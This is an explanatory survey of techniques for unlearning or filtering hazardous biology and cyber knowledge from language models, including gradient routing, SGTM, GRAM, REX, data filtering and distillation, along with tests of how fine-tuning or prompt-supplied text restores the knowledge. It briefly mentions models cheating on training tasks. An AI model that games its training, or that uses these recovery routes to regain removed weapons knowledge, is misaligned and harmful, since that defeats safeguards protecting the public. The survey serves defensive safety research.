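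CIR was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. After unlearning, the model was retrained on some of the facts and tested on the others, as in Deeb and Roger's work. CIR's lasting reduction in biology accuracy was 80 times that of circuit breaking, and it raised the model's error on Wikipedia text by only 0.1%. The ratio is large partly because circuit breaking had little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so circuit breaking's lasting reduction must have been about 1.25 points at most.

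CIR works from a list of facts, with three simple sentences for each question. Sondej and Yang say that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write them, and the list would be dangerous to publish. Translation may be another weak point. In a small test of ordinary unlearning, a change aimed at an English sentence about Paris carried over to German at 54% of its strength, to Russian at 16% and to Portuguese at 4%.

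Li and colleagues retested CIR alongside their own method, which stops training from creating new suppressors. Their method estimates which weights help produce the unwanted answer and largely blocks changes to the rest. They then retrained the models on a fifth of the forget set. The table shows WMDP biology scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% |
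| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% |
| Blocking new suppressors | 31.9% | 32.5% |

This is useful support for CIR from a second team, but the retraining was light, with only small adapters trained for three passes through the data. Even the model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered only to 52.4%, although Doshi and Stickland measured the original model at 71.0% and saw nearly full recovery after fine-tuning on web pages. The new method also uses CIR's way of disrupting internal signals and improves on CIR's score after retraining by less than one point, so most of the durability may come from what the two share.

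To keep compression from bringing the knowledge back, Sadhu and colleagues propose making fewer, larger changes to the model. Their method, MANSU, estimates which parts of the model contribute most to the hazardous answers and limits the changes to about 3% of the weights. Within that 3%, it avoids the weights that matter most for other text. It then enlarges any change smaller than the rounding gap so that it survives compression.

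Compression did not raise the WMDP score of any MANSU-treated model. On biology, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.0% to 39.0% and Qwen3-8B from 61.7% to 58.1%. Sadhu and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that compression strengthens the unlearning. However, they don't report how the untreated models scored after compression, which often lowers a model's accuracy anyway. The compressed models also retained a good deal of biology knowledge, compared with scores of 76.3% and 80.3% for the untreated models. The main experiments do not include further training after unlearning, which restored the most knowledge in the other studies.

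## Can hazardous knowledge be gathered in one part of a model and cut out?

*Knowledge localisation* works on the same principle as phytoextraction. Training concentrates hazardous knowledge in a marked group of weights, and the developer then deletes those weights.

Gathering knowledge in one part of a model and cutting it out has worked in small models trained for this from the start. One of them needed as much text to relearn the deleted subject as a model trained without that subject needed to learn it. The method has worked less well in finished models, where the knowledge is already spread through the weights. In the main experiment of this kind, cutting seems to have caused a lasting loss of about a third of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology.

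A developer could also search a finished model for the weights that hold the knowledge and delete only those. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which models pruned this way relearned what they had lost very quickly, possibly because the right weights are so hard to identify after training. Their method instead chooses where the knowledge will be stored before the model learns it.

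### Gradient routing

For each weight, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask. In its simplest form,

change in a weight = −(learning rate) × (mask for this text and this weight) × (gradient).

Training on the text updates the weight as usual where the mask is 1. Where the mask is 0, that text doesn't change the weight, although the model still uses it to make the prediction.

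Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers, directed what the model learned from selected words in those stories into the new units, and deleted them at the end. A few steps of training on the other stories then repaired some of the damage.

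When every forest story was labelled, data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, gave the best protection. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after the researchers retrained both models on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew as more text was routed. Cloud and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings, such as which text to route and where in the model to route it.

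They then tested a case closer to real hazards, using a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "PCR", and routed them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units was imprecise. It raised the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token, by 1.69 on the WMDP biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages.

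Brief training on web pages repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two of the WMDP texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on web pages. This gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the cut had removed more than those words. The effect was still small, since a rise of 0.18 means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability, on a geometric average.

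### Why unlabelled text drifts to the marked weights

No classifier finds every hazardous document in a pretraining collection. What a model learns from the missed documents can spread through all its weights if the developer only filters the data, whereas gradient routing still concentrates much of it in the marked weights. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*.

Their explanation is that labelled text builds up useful features in the marked weights, and that these features also help the model predict related unlabelled text. The error on that text is therefore already small, so the other weights have little left to learn from it.

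In a toy model with two weights, the prediction is the sum of a marked weight *m* and an ordinary weight *r*. Both start at zero, and the correct answer is 1. Each labelled text moves only *m* towards the answer, while each unlabelled text moves *m* and *r* by the same amount. If half the texts have labels, *m* takes two steps for each step that *r* takes, and learning stops with *m* at 2/3 and *r* at 1/3. Deleting *m* then leaves a third of the answer in the model. If 80% of the texts have labels, only a sixth is left. If the developer instead filters out the labelled texts, the unlabelled ones push *r* to 1.

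Absorption can also draw in related knowledge that the developer did not label. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one number in the model's internal signal. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This helps a developer whose labels cover only the most obvious hazardous text, but it also suggests that removing the hazardous knowledge may remove related knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

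### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a refined version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and feed-forward units, which process the result. In the paper's largest model, SGTM marks one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in every layer. It then treats text in three ways.

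| Training text | Marked weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Active, and learn | Active, but do not learn |
| Labelled harmless | Switched off | Active, and learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, and learn | Active, and learn |

Training on the harmless text makes the rest of the model less dependent on the marked weights, so deleting them does less damage. The developer deletes them by setting them to zero.

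The earlier method blocked error signals passing back through chosen layers, which also disturbed what other parts of the model learned. SGTM works across all layers, calculating every gradient normally and then discarding those that would let hazardous text change unmarked weights. In tests with the same labels, it removed more of the target knowledge than the earlier method and did less harm to the rest of the model's knowledge.

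Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the unmarked weights by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leak was therefore about 0.7%. Under filtering it would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns as much from unlabelled Spanish as any other model would.

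Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The gradients also partly fitted the absorption account. When the researchers switched off all the masks and showed a trained model Spanish, the marked weights received much stronger updates than they did from English. The unmarked weights received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish, so the size of the updates does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

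### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The aim was to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, so the labelling errors were realistic. For example, an article filed under medicine may contain a good deal of biology.

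Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filtered models. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology text needed to reach the ordinary model's level |
|---|---|
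| SGTM, after deletion | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Ordinary model treated with RMU | 13 million tokens |

This counts as removal by the relearning standard, because a model that had once stored its knowledge of biology in the marked weights needed as much text to relearn it as a model that had never seen articles on biology or the neighbouring subjects.

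A worse model might learn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the SGTM model's. SGTM then performed about as well as the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at first and later followed the same path. They take the faster initial drop as a sign that SGTM had erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

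All these comparisons use loss as a stand-in for capability. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and loss on biology articles does not directly measure whether a model could help someone use a pathogen. The researchers ruled out two ways the loss could mislead. They adjusted each model's output so that a few words with extremely low probabilities could not inflate the average, and they checked that the loss had risen across biology text in general.

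In general knowledge unrelated to biology, the SGTM model was about as good as an ordinary model trained with 5% to 6% less computing. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, it was about as good as one trained with 38% less, compared with 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one. Filtering improved general knowledge a little, because the time saved was used to train the models on other articles.

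A less obvious drawback is that the model was weak at biology even before deletion, predicting it only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing. The strict masking had kept biology out of most of the model, and the small marked part could not learn much of it alone. This resembles phytoextraction in which the crop takes up little metal and much of the benefit comes from keeping metal out of the soil in the first place.

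When Shilov and colleagues loosened the masks and marked more units, the full model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computing. After deletion, it matched one trained with 12%, compared with 1% under the strict settings. The relearning test used the strict settings, so its result may not apply to the version with a useful full model.

### Modules for several kinds of knowledge

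A developer may want to remove virology for one group of users and cybersecurity for another. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). In each layer, a large core block is always active, and a small module for each sensitive subject can be switched on or off. The output of the layer is

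output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …,

where *x* is the incoming signal and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

Text on virology activates the core and the virology module. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General text trains the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core adapts to having one present. The developer removes a subject by deleting its module.

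The core can be set to learn from sensitive text more or less often. As in SGTM, learning from it more often makes the full model better but the cut less effective. Roland and colleagues measure both effects with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the treated model's loss. A ratio of 1 means that the treated model predicts a subject as well as the finished ordinary model. In a test on children's stories, when the core never learned from the special topics, the ratio was 0.88 for those topics with their module on and 0.69 with it off. When the core always learned from them, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

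One of those topics was meetings with aliens. The model had to continue a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, it wrote that Samuel found a small glowing alien. When the module was off, the story was still coherent, but he found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The realistic experiments used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Together they made up 1% of the text. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and at every size the reduced model closely matched one trained on filtered data. The gap between retained and lost knowledge was also wider in larger models. However, the evidence for this trend includes only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and a change in the training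 procedure made the 5-billion-parameter model's result for retained virology unusually high.

To see whether a deleted subject came back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of text about it. In the story experiments, which used a smaller sample, the average ratio for removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With an unlearning method that pushes the model towards random guesses on the forget set, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost full recovery. The fine-tuning in these tests was modest, and the researchers expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

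GRAM's advantage was clearest when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers removed the labels from half the data. Filtering and an adapter-based method had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM used it to train the core and all the modules together. After deletion, the compute ratio for the removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. For general text, the ratio was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering.

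Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core should keep, so the score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remained. The test may make GRAM look more effective than it is, because the missing labels were spread evenly over the data. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unusual, and these might be less likely to activate the right module. SGTM's Wikipedia test is somewhat reassuring on this point because it used labels from a real classifier.

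With complete labels, the adapter method did about as well as GRAM. The adapter method trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then adds a small adapter for each sensitive subject. It is simpler than GRAM, and the main weights are never trained on hazardous text. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without loss.

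Neither SGTM nor GRAM has been tested with the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing at that later stage, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, to remove cheating on training tasks rather than hazardous knowledge.

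### Cutting knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require a developer to restart pretraining. With REX, Jin and colleagues start with a finished model and aim to gather its hazardous knowledge in removable experts. A forerunner, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), dealt with classifiers trained on corrupted data. It added new weights to a trained classifier, redirected the effect of the corrupted examples into them, and then removed those weights.

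REX relies on the mixture-of-experts design, which many large models use to save computing. The experts take the place of the one large feed-forward block in each layer. Qwen3.5, for instance, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. For every token, the router scores the experts and activates the top eight. The layer then adds up their outputs,

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*x*),

where *E* is the output of a chosen expert and *g* is its share of the total. Experts are separate blocks of weights, so a developer can add or remove one without rebuilding the layer.

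The method has five stages:

1. **Expansion.** For each expert, the developer counts how much more often the router chooses it for hazardous text than for general text. The eight with the largest difference in each layer are copied to make eight new experts. The originals of those eight stay in place at reduced strength, half in the case of Qwen3.5 and biology.
2. **Masking.** Hazardous text may change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. General text also passes through the model with the new experts switched off, so the old ones have to handle it alone. The attention heads and other shared weights stay frozen.
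3. **Routing.** Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. For biology, the target is at least 65% to 75% of the routing share on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text.
4. **Excision.** The developer deletes the new experts and the parts of the router that point to them.
5. **Cleanup.** A light round of RMU scrambles the signals that hazardous text still produces in the remaining model.

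After the third stage, the new experts' share of hazardous biology text had risen from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, which had much less training text, the share reached only 35–47%.

The word "relocation" in the paper's title is a little misleading. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, the new experts did not learn during the masking stage and remained copies of old experts with a little random noise added. The developer had duplicated the knowledge and sent hazardous text to the duplicates, while the originals faded through weakening and retraining on general text. Harvesting metal lowers the amount in the soil by exactly what is carried away. In these four cases, the knowledge was reduced when the originals faded, and the excision removed the copies that had made up for that loss.

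A control experiment on Intern-S2 shows that it matters which experts are deleted. The biology score was 79.4% before excision. Deleting eight random old experts from each layer and keeping the new ones left it at 78.9% on average over five trials. Deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%.

Researchers can also check roughly how much of the drop in score came from the part they removed, a kind of accounting that field trials of phytoextraction often fail. After excision and cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 32.4% on WMDP biology. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back and changed nothing else, it scored 80.8%, close to its original 83.2%, so most of the drop could be traced to the deleted experts. In the same check, Gemma 4 recovered to 71.0%, compared with 78.9% originally, but Intern-S2 reached only 61.9%, compared with 83.4%, so in Intern-S2 the cleanup was still suppressing knowledge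 after the experts were restored.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

The accounting does not show how much of the fall would last. REX combines a cut with RMU, and ordinary fine-tuning mostly undoes RMU when it is used alone. Jin and colleagues recorded the score after each step. They also fine-tuned the cut and cleaned models directly on the same 250 million tokens of instruction data they had used to test the other unlearning methods. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent.

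| Model and subject | Original | After excision | After cleanup | After direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 35.9 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 35.7 |

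On Qwen3.5, the cut lowered the biology score by 20.3 points and the cleanup lowered it by another 30.5. Fine-tuning then added 30.6 points, which returned the score to about its level before the cleanup, and it rose no further. This suggests that fine-tuning restored the knowledge the cleanup had suppressed but not the knowledge the cut had removed. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, losing 34.7 points in the cleanup and regaining 35.0.

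This interpretation is inferred from the scores; Jin and colleagues do not make it themselves. The other four rows only partly fit it. On Gemma 4, fine-tuning restored 22.1 of the 36.6 biology points that the cleanup had removed. In cybersecurity, it restored between a third and a half. No row's score ended more than 0.3 points above its level after excision. The excised part therefore stayed out in all six rows, while the suppressed part returned fully in two and partly in four.

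The close match on Qwen3.5 could still be a coincidence. The published results do not include a direct test, which would fine-tune the model after excision and before any cleanup to see whether the score stayed near 62.9%. The nearest control applies the same RMU cleanup to the original model without cutting it. Fine-tuning then raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 41.6% to 78.8%, which was 15.8 points higher than the score of the model that had also been cut. The difference was 16.4 points on Intern-S2 and 15.8 on Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, the differences for the three models were 7.6, 8.8 and 1.9 points respectively. By this measure too, cutting has a lasting effect, though a somewhat smaller one.

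Fine-tuning on general data gives little evidence of how fast the model would relearn biology from virology papers. SGTM passed a relearning test that nobody has yet run on REX.

### The headline result depends on who does the fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues give a much better figure as their main result. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scores 42.8% on biology with REX, compared with 78.3% with RMU. The corresponding REX scores are 55.0% for Intern-S2 and 41.3% for Gemma 4. To get these REX scores, the developer puts the deleted experts back into the cleaned model, fine-tunes the whole model, and cuts the experts out again before release.

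They attribute this to the router, which keeps sending hazardous text to the new experts during fine-tuning, so that whatever the model learns from it is stored in those experts and removed with them. But the instruction data had no life-science material, so the router can have had little hazardous text to send. Absorption may also play a part. While the experts are attached, the model already handles biology well, so training is less likely to repair the signals that the cleanup scrambled.

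Either way, the protection depends on having the experts attached during fine-tuning. A company can attach them for its own instruction training, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them and can only fine-tune what is left. The closest test of this is the direct route, which ended at 63.0%. On Qwen3.5, the developer's route preserves about 80% of the original reduction and the direct route about 40%, compared with 13% for RMU. Starting from the released model's 42.8% might be slightly harder for an outsider than starting from the cleaned base model, but the published experiments do not fine-tune the released model a second time.

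So 63.0% is the more relevant figure for an open-weight release. It is still 20 points below the original model's score, a drop of about 35% of that model's margin above guessing. The reduction is real, but the model is far from lacking the knowledge.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Cutting also removes harmless knowledge from neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, the general exam, fell from 86.9% to 66.9% after excision and cleanup, and recovered to 72.8% in the version fine-tuned with the experts attached. Its score on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The other two models also lost 20 points or more on biology and health. When cybersecurity was the target, Qwen3.5's score on the four computer science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

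An overall MMLU score hides most of this, because biology and health make up only 15% of the questions. More than half of Qwen3.5's 5.2-point overall drop came from those subjects, so a medical student would notice it far more than a historian.

RMU alone did much less damage here. On Intern-S2, it lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, but the model still scored 85.8% on the neighbouring subjects, compared with 88.7% originally and 68.2% after excision followed by RMU. Jin and colleagues see this as evidence that RMU suppresses answers to the target questions and leaves the surrounding knowledge alone, whereas excision removes both. This interpretation fits the results after fine-tuning. It also means that the more lasting method removes knowledge that doctors and students use, and some of that loss may be unavoidable if the hazardous and harmless facts depend on the same ideas.

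### A full and a reduced model from one training run

Unlike most unlearning, localisation gives the developer two models from one training run. The version with the marked weights can serve vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, and the version without them can go to everyone else. GRAM's four modules allow 16 possible combinations. Roland and colleagues calculate that training five versions of their model would cost five times as much with filtering, which needs a separate run for each.

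The full version is only worth having if it is good at the sensitive subject. REX does well. After instruction training, its full Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP biology, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary model given the same training. Across all six combinations, the full models scored between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower than the ordinary ones. SGTM does badly under its strict settings because its full model learned little biology.

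The deleted part also has to be stored safely, much like the ash from a cadmium crop. In REX, the full and released models share every weight except the new experts, so anyone who obtained those experts could add them to the released model and have the full version without further training. A developer with no vetted users to serve can avoid that risk by destroying the experts.

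## Does training a clean model do better than cleaning a trained one?

SGTM, GRAM and REX all let a model learn hazardous material and then cut part of the model out. Data filtering avoids the cutting by keeping the material out of the training text, and distillation does so by training a second model to copy the first one's answers without reusing its weights. In published tests, both withstood later training much better than ordinary unlearning did. But filtering only helps before a model is trained, and the most durable forms of distillation take well over half as much compute as training again.

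### Leaving documents out

The fullest public test of filtering came in August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions.

Their filter has two stages:

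1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and kept those relevant to biological risk, 6,178 in all. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** A smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining documents and decides which to drop.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses both the list and the classifier on the annealing text.

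Running both filtering stages on all the text added 0.83% to the number of arithmetic operations needed for training, but the increase in machine time was larger. Filtering used 80 processors for about a day and a half, and one training run used 128 for about five days, so filtering took almost a fifth as much processor time as training. A developer can use the filtered text to train more than one model, however.

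### What the filter catches and what it wrongly drops

A filter's *recall* is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. On test papers sorted by experts, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to the test, precision fell to 44%, meaning that more than half of the documents the list caught were harmless.

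They did not measure accuracy on the training text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. One of their variants suggests that precision was lower there. That variant used both stages and dropped only the documents the classifier scored above 0.5, which were 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right, most of the 8.42% that the strong filter dropped was harmless.

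Even the two-stage filter made odd mistakes, partly because its threshold in the main experiments was very low (0.0105). It removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from copying.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers removed those 405 questions from the multiple-choice version. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without being shown the four options together. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

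| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. In multiple choice, it still beat guessing by about ten points, more than half the unfiltered model's margin. Some of its margin may come from skill at taking tests, and some may come from biology learned from documents the filter let through.

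Losing the wrongly dropped text barely lowered scores on the general tests. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point, and the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points. Almost all of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage. But a model could know less than it should about the Covid pandemic and still score almost the same on these tests, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

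### Teaching a filtered model the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They went through the papers twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' biology scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards of other kinds had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

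Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but a model treated with circuit breaking quickly recovered its knowledge. Filtered models pass this kind of check, which RMU-treated models failed, because they have no suppressed knowledge for the training to restore.

The resistance is large compared with that of other methods but small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training the model took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because the money also paid for expert-written questions, and the papers used in the attack came from a public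 database. But text with real instructions for a weapon would be much harder to find.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

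O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and mixed the results into the annealing text, hoping this would make the real biology harder to teach the model later than if it had only been left out. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the model's biology scores. They suspect that exposure to the subject, even through false papers, improved the model's guesses.

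### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and dropping the whole document wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but it is not trained to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaces them in the input.

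The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. In their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering with the blank marker reduced prediction of medical text to the level of an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

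Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend for document filtering. This is encouraging because a larger model might have learned more from the few documents a filter misses. Labelling errors still weaken the filter. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can work if the developer sets it to flag more text, though this also removes more harmless text. SGTM and GRAM are alternatives when labels are poor.

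Another worry is that a model needs to know something about a danger to refuse requests about it. Earlier studies of toxic language gave this some support, since models trained on less toxic text were sometimes harder to teach to refuse. But Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the results differ because a filter can keep out scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small share of the documents, but not rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which take no special knowledge and can be learned from almost any text.

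### What developers do in practice

In the same month as O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose a small classifier with an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Filtering lowered a mid-sized model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its margin over guessing, with no significant loss on the other tests. Stricter settings mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

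Chen and colleagues' results also show why a filter's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. A larger classifier, which needed more compute, scored higher than the small one on these documents, at 0.96. But when they added it as a second check on what the small one flagged, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real web pages. They did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

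According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers used some basic filtering for safety by January 2026. Its effect is hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what developers said about their filtering in 2025 and found no precise account of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave more detail when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said it had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to Maier's summary (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Moonshot noticed that the model had become better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in the mid-training text (mid-training is a stage like annealing) and in the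 reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot's in-house test requires the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. The filtered model was still much better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

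This is a weak result for filtering, but it only tests filtering after pretraining. Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, which was already pretrained, and the company describes no removal of security text from that stage. Writing an attack also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic warns of this problem for both filtering and GRAM, which it has not applied to any Claude model. It says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

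Kyle O'Brien, who led the 2025 study, has become more critical of how companies use filtering. In autumn 2026 he called Moonshot's results "pretty weak", worried that developers were treating filtering as a complete solution, and thought his own paper might have been too optimistic (O'Brien, 2026). He believes that filtering stops a model from learning a subject, but that an open-weight model must also resist people who later teach it the subject or supply the material in a prompt, and that no known method achieves this reliably.

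### Copying behaviour into new weights

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered text can try distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher in the relearning experiment described earlier had never seen the forget set, so a developer who had such a model would have nothing to unlearn. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* therefore also tested the more useful case, in which the teacher is an ordinary model that has undergone unlearning.

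The student starts from random weights and reads the same kind of text that the teacher was trained on. At each position, training reduces the difference between their predictions, measured as

L = Σ p(*t*) × log(p(*t*) / q(*t*)),

where p(*t*) is the probability that the teacher gives to the token *t*, q(*t*) is the student's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. L is zero when the two agree exactly.

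Suppose the teacher was trained on Korean, and unlearning has made it give every possible next token the same probability on Korean text. Its weights may still hold most of what it learned about the language, but the student learns to copy its predictions, which contain nothing that could teach it Korean.

The researchers tested this by trying to remove Korean from models of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean. They also tried to remove multiplication and division, but keep addition and subtraction, in models of 300 million parameters that had learned arithmetic. The students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some took about as long as a model trained on filtered data.

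The student model can only be as good as its teacher. RMU left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that pushes the model towards random guesses. The student trained from the RMU teacher was also easier to retrain.

### Paying for durability

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. Each weight *w* becomes

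(1 − α) × *w* + α × β × noise,

where α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the strength of the random noise. With α at 0, the copy is unchanged. With both at 1, it is a completely fresh start. For example, if α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise happens to be 0.30, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 + 0.018 = 0.218. At settings like these the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights.

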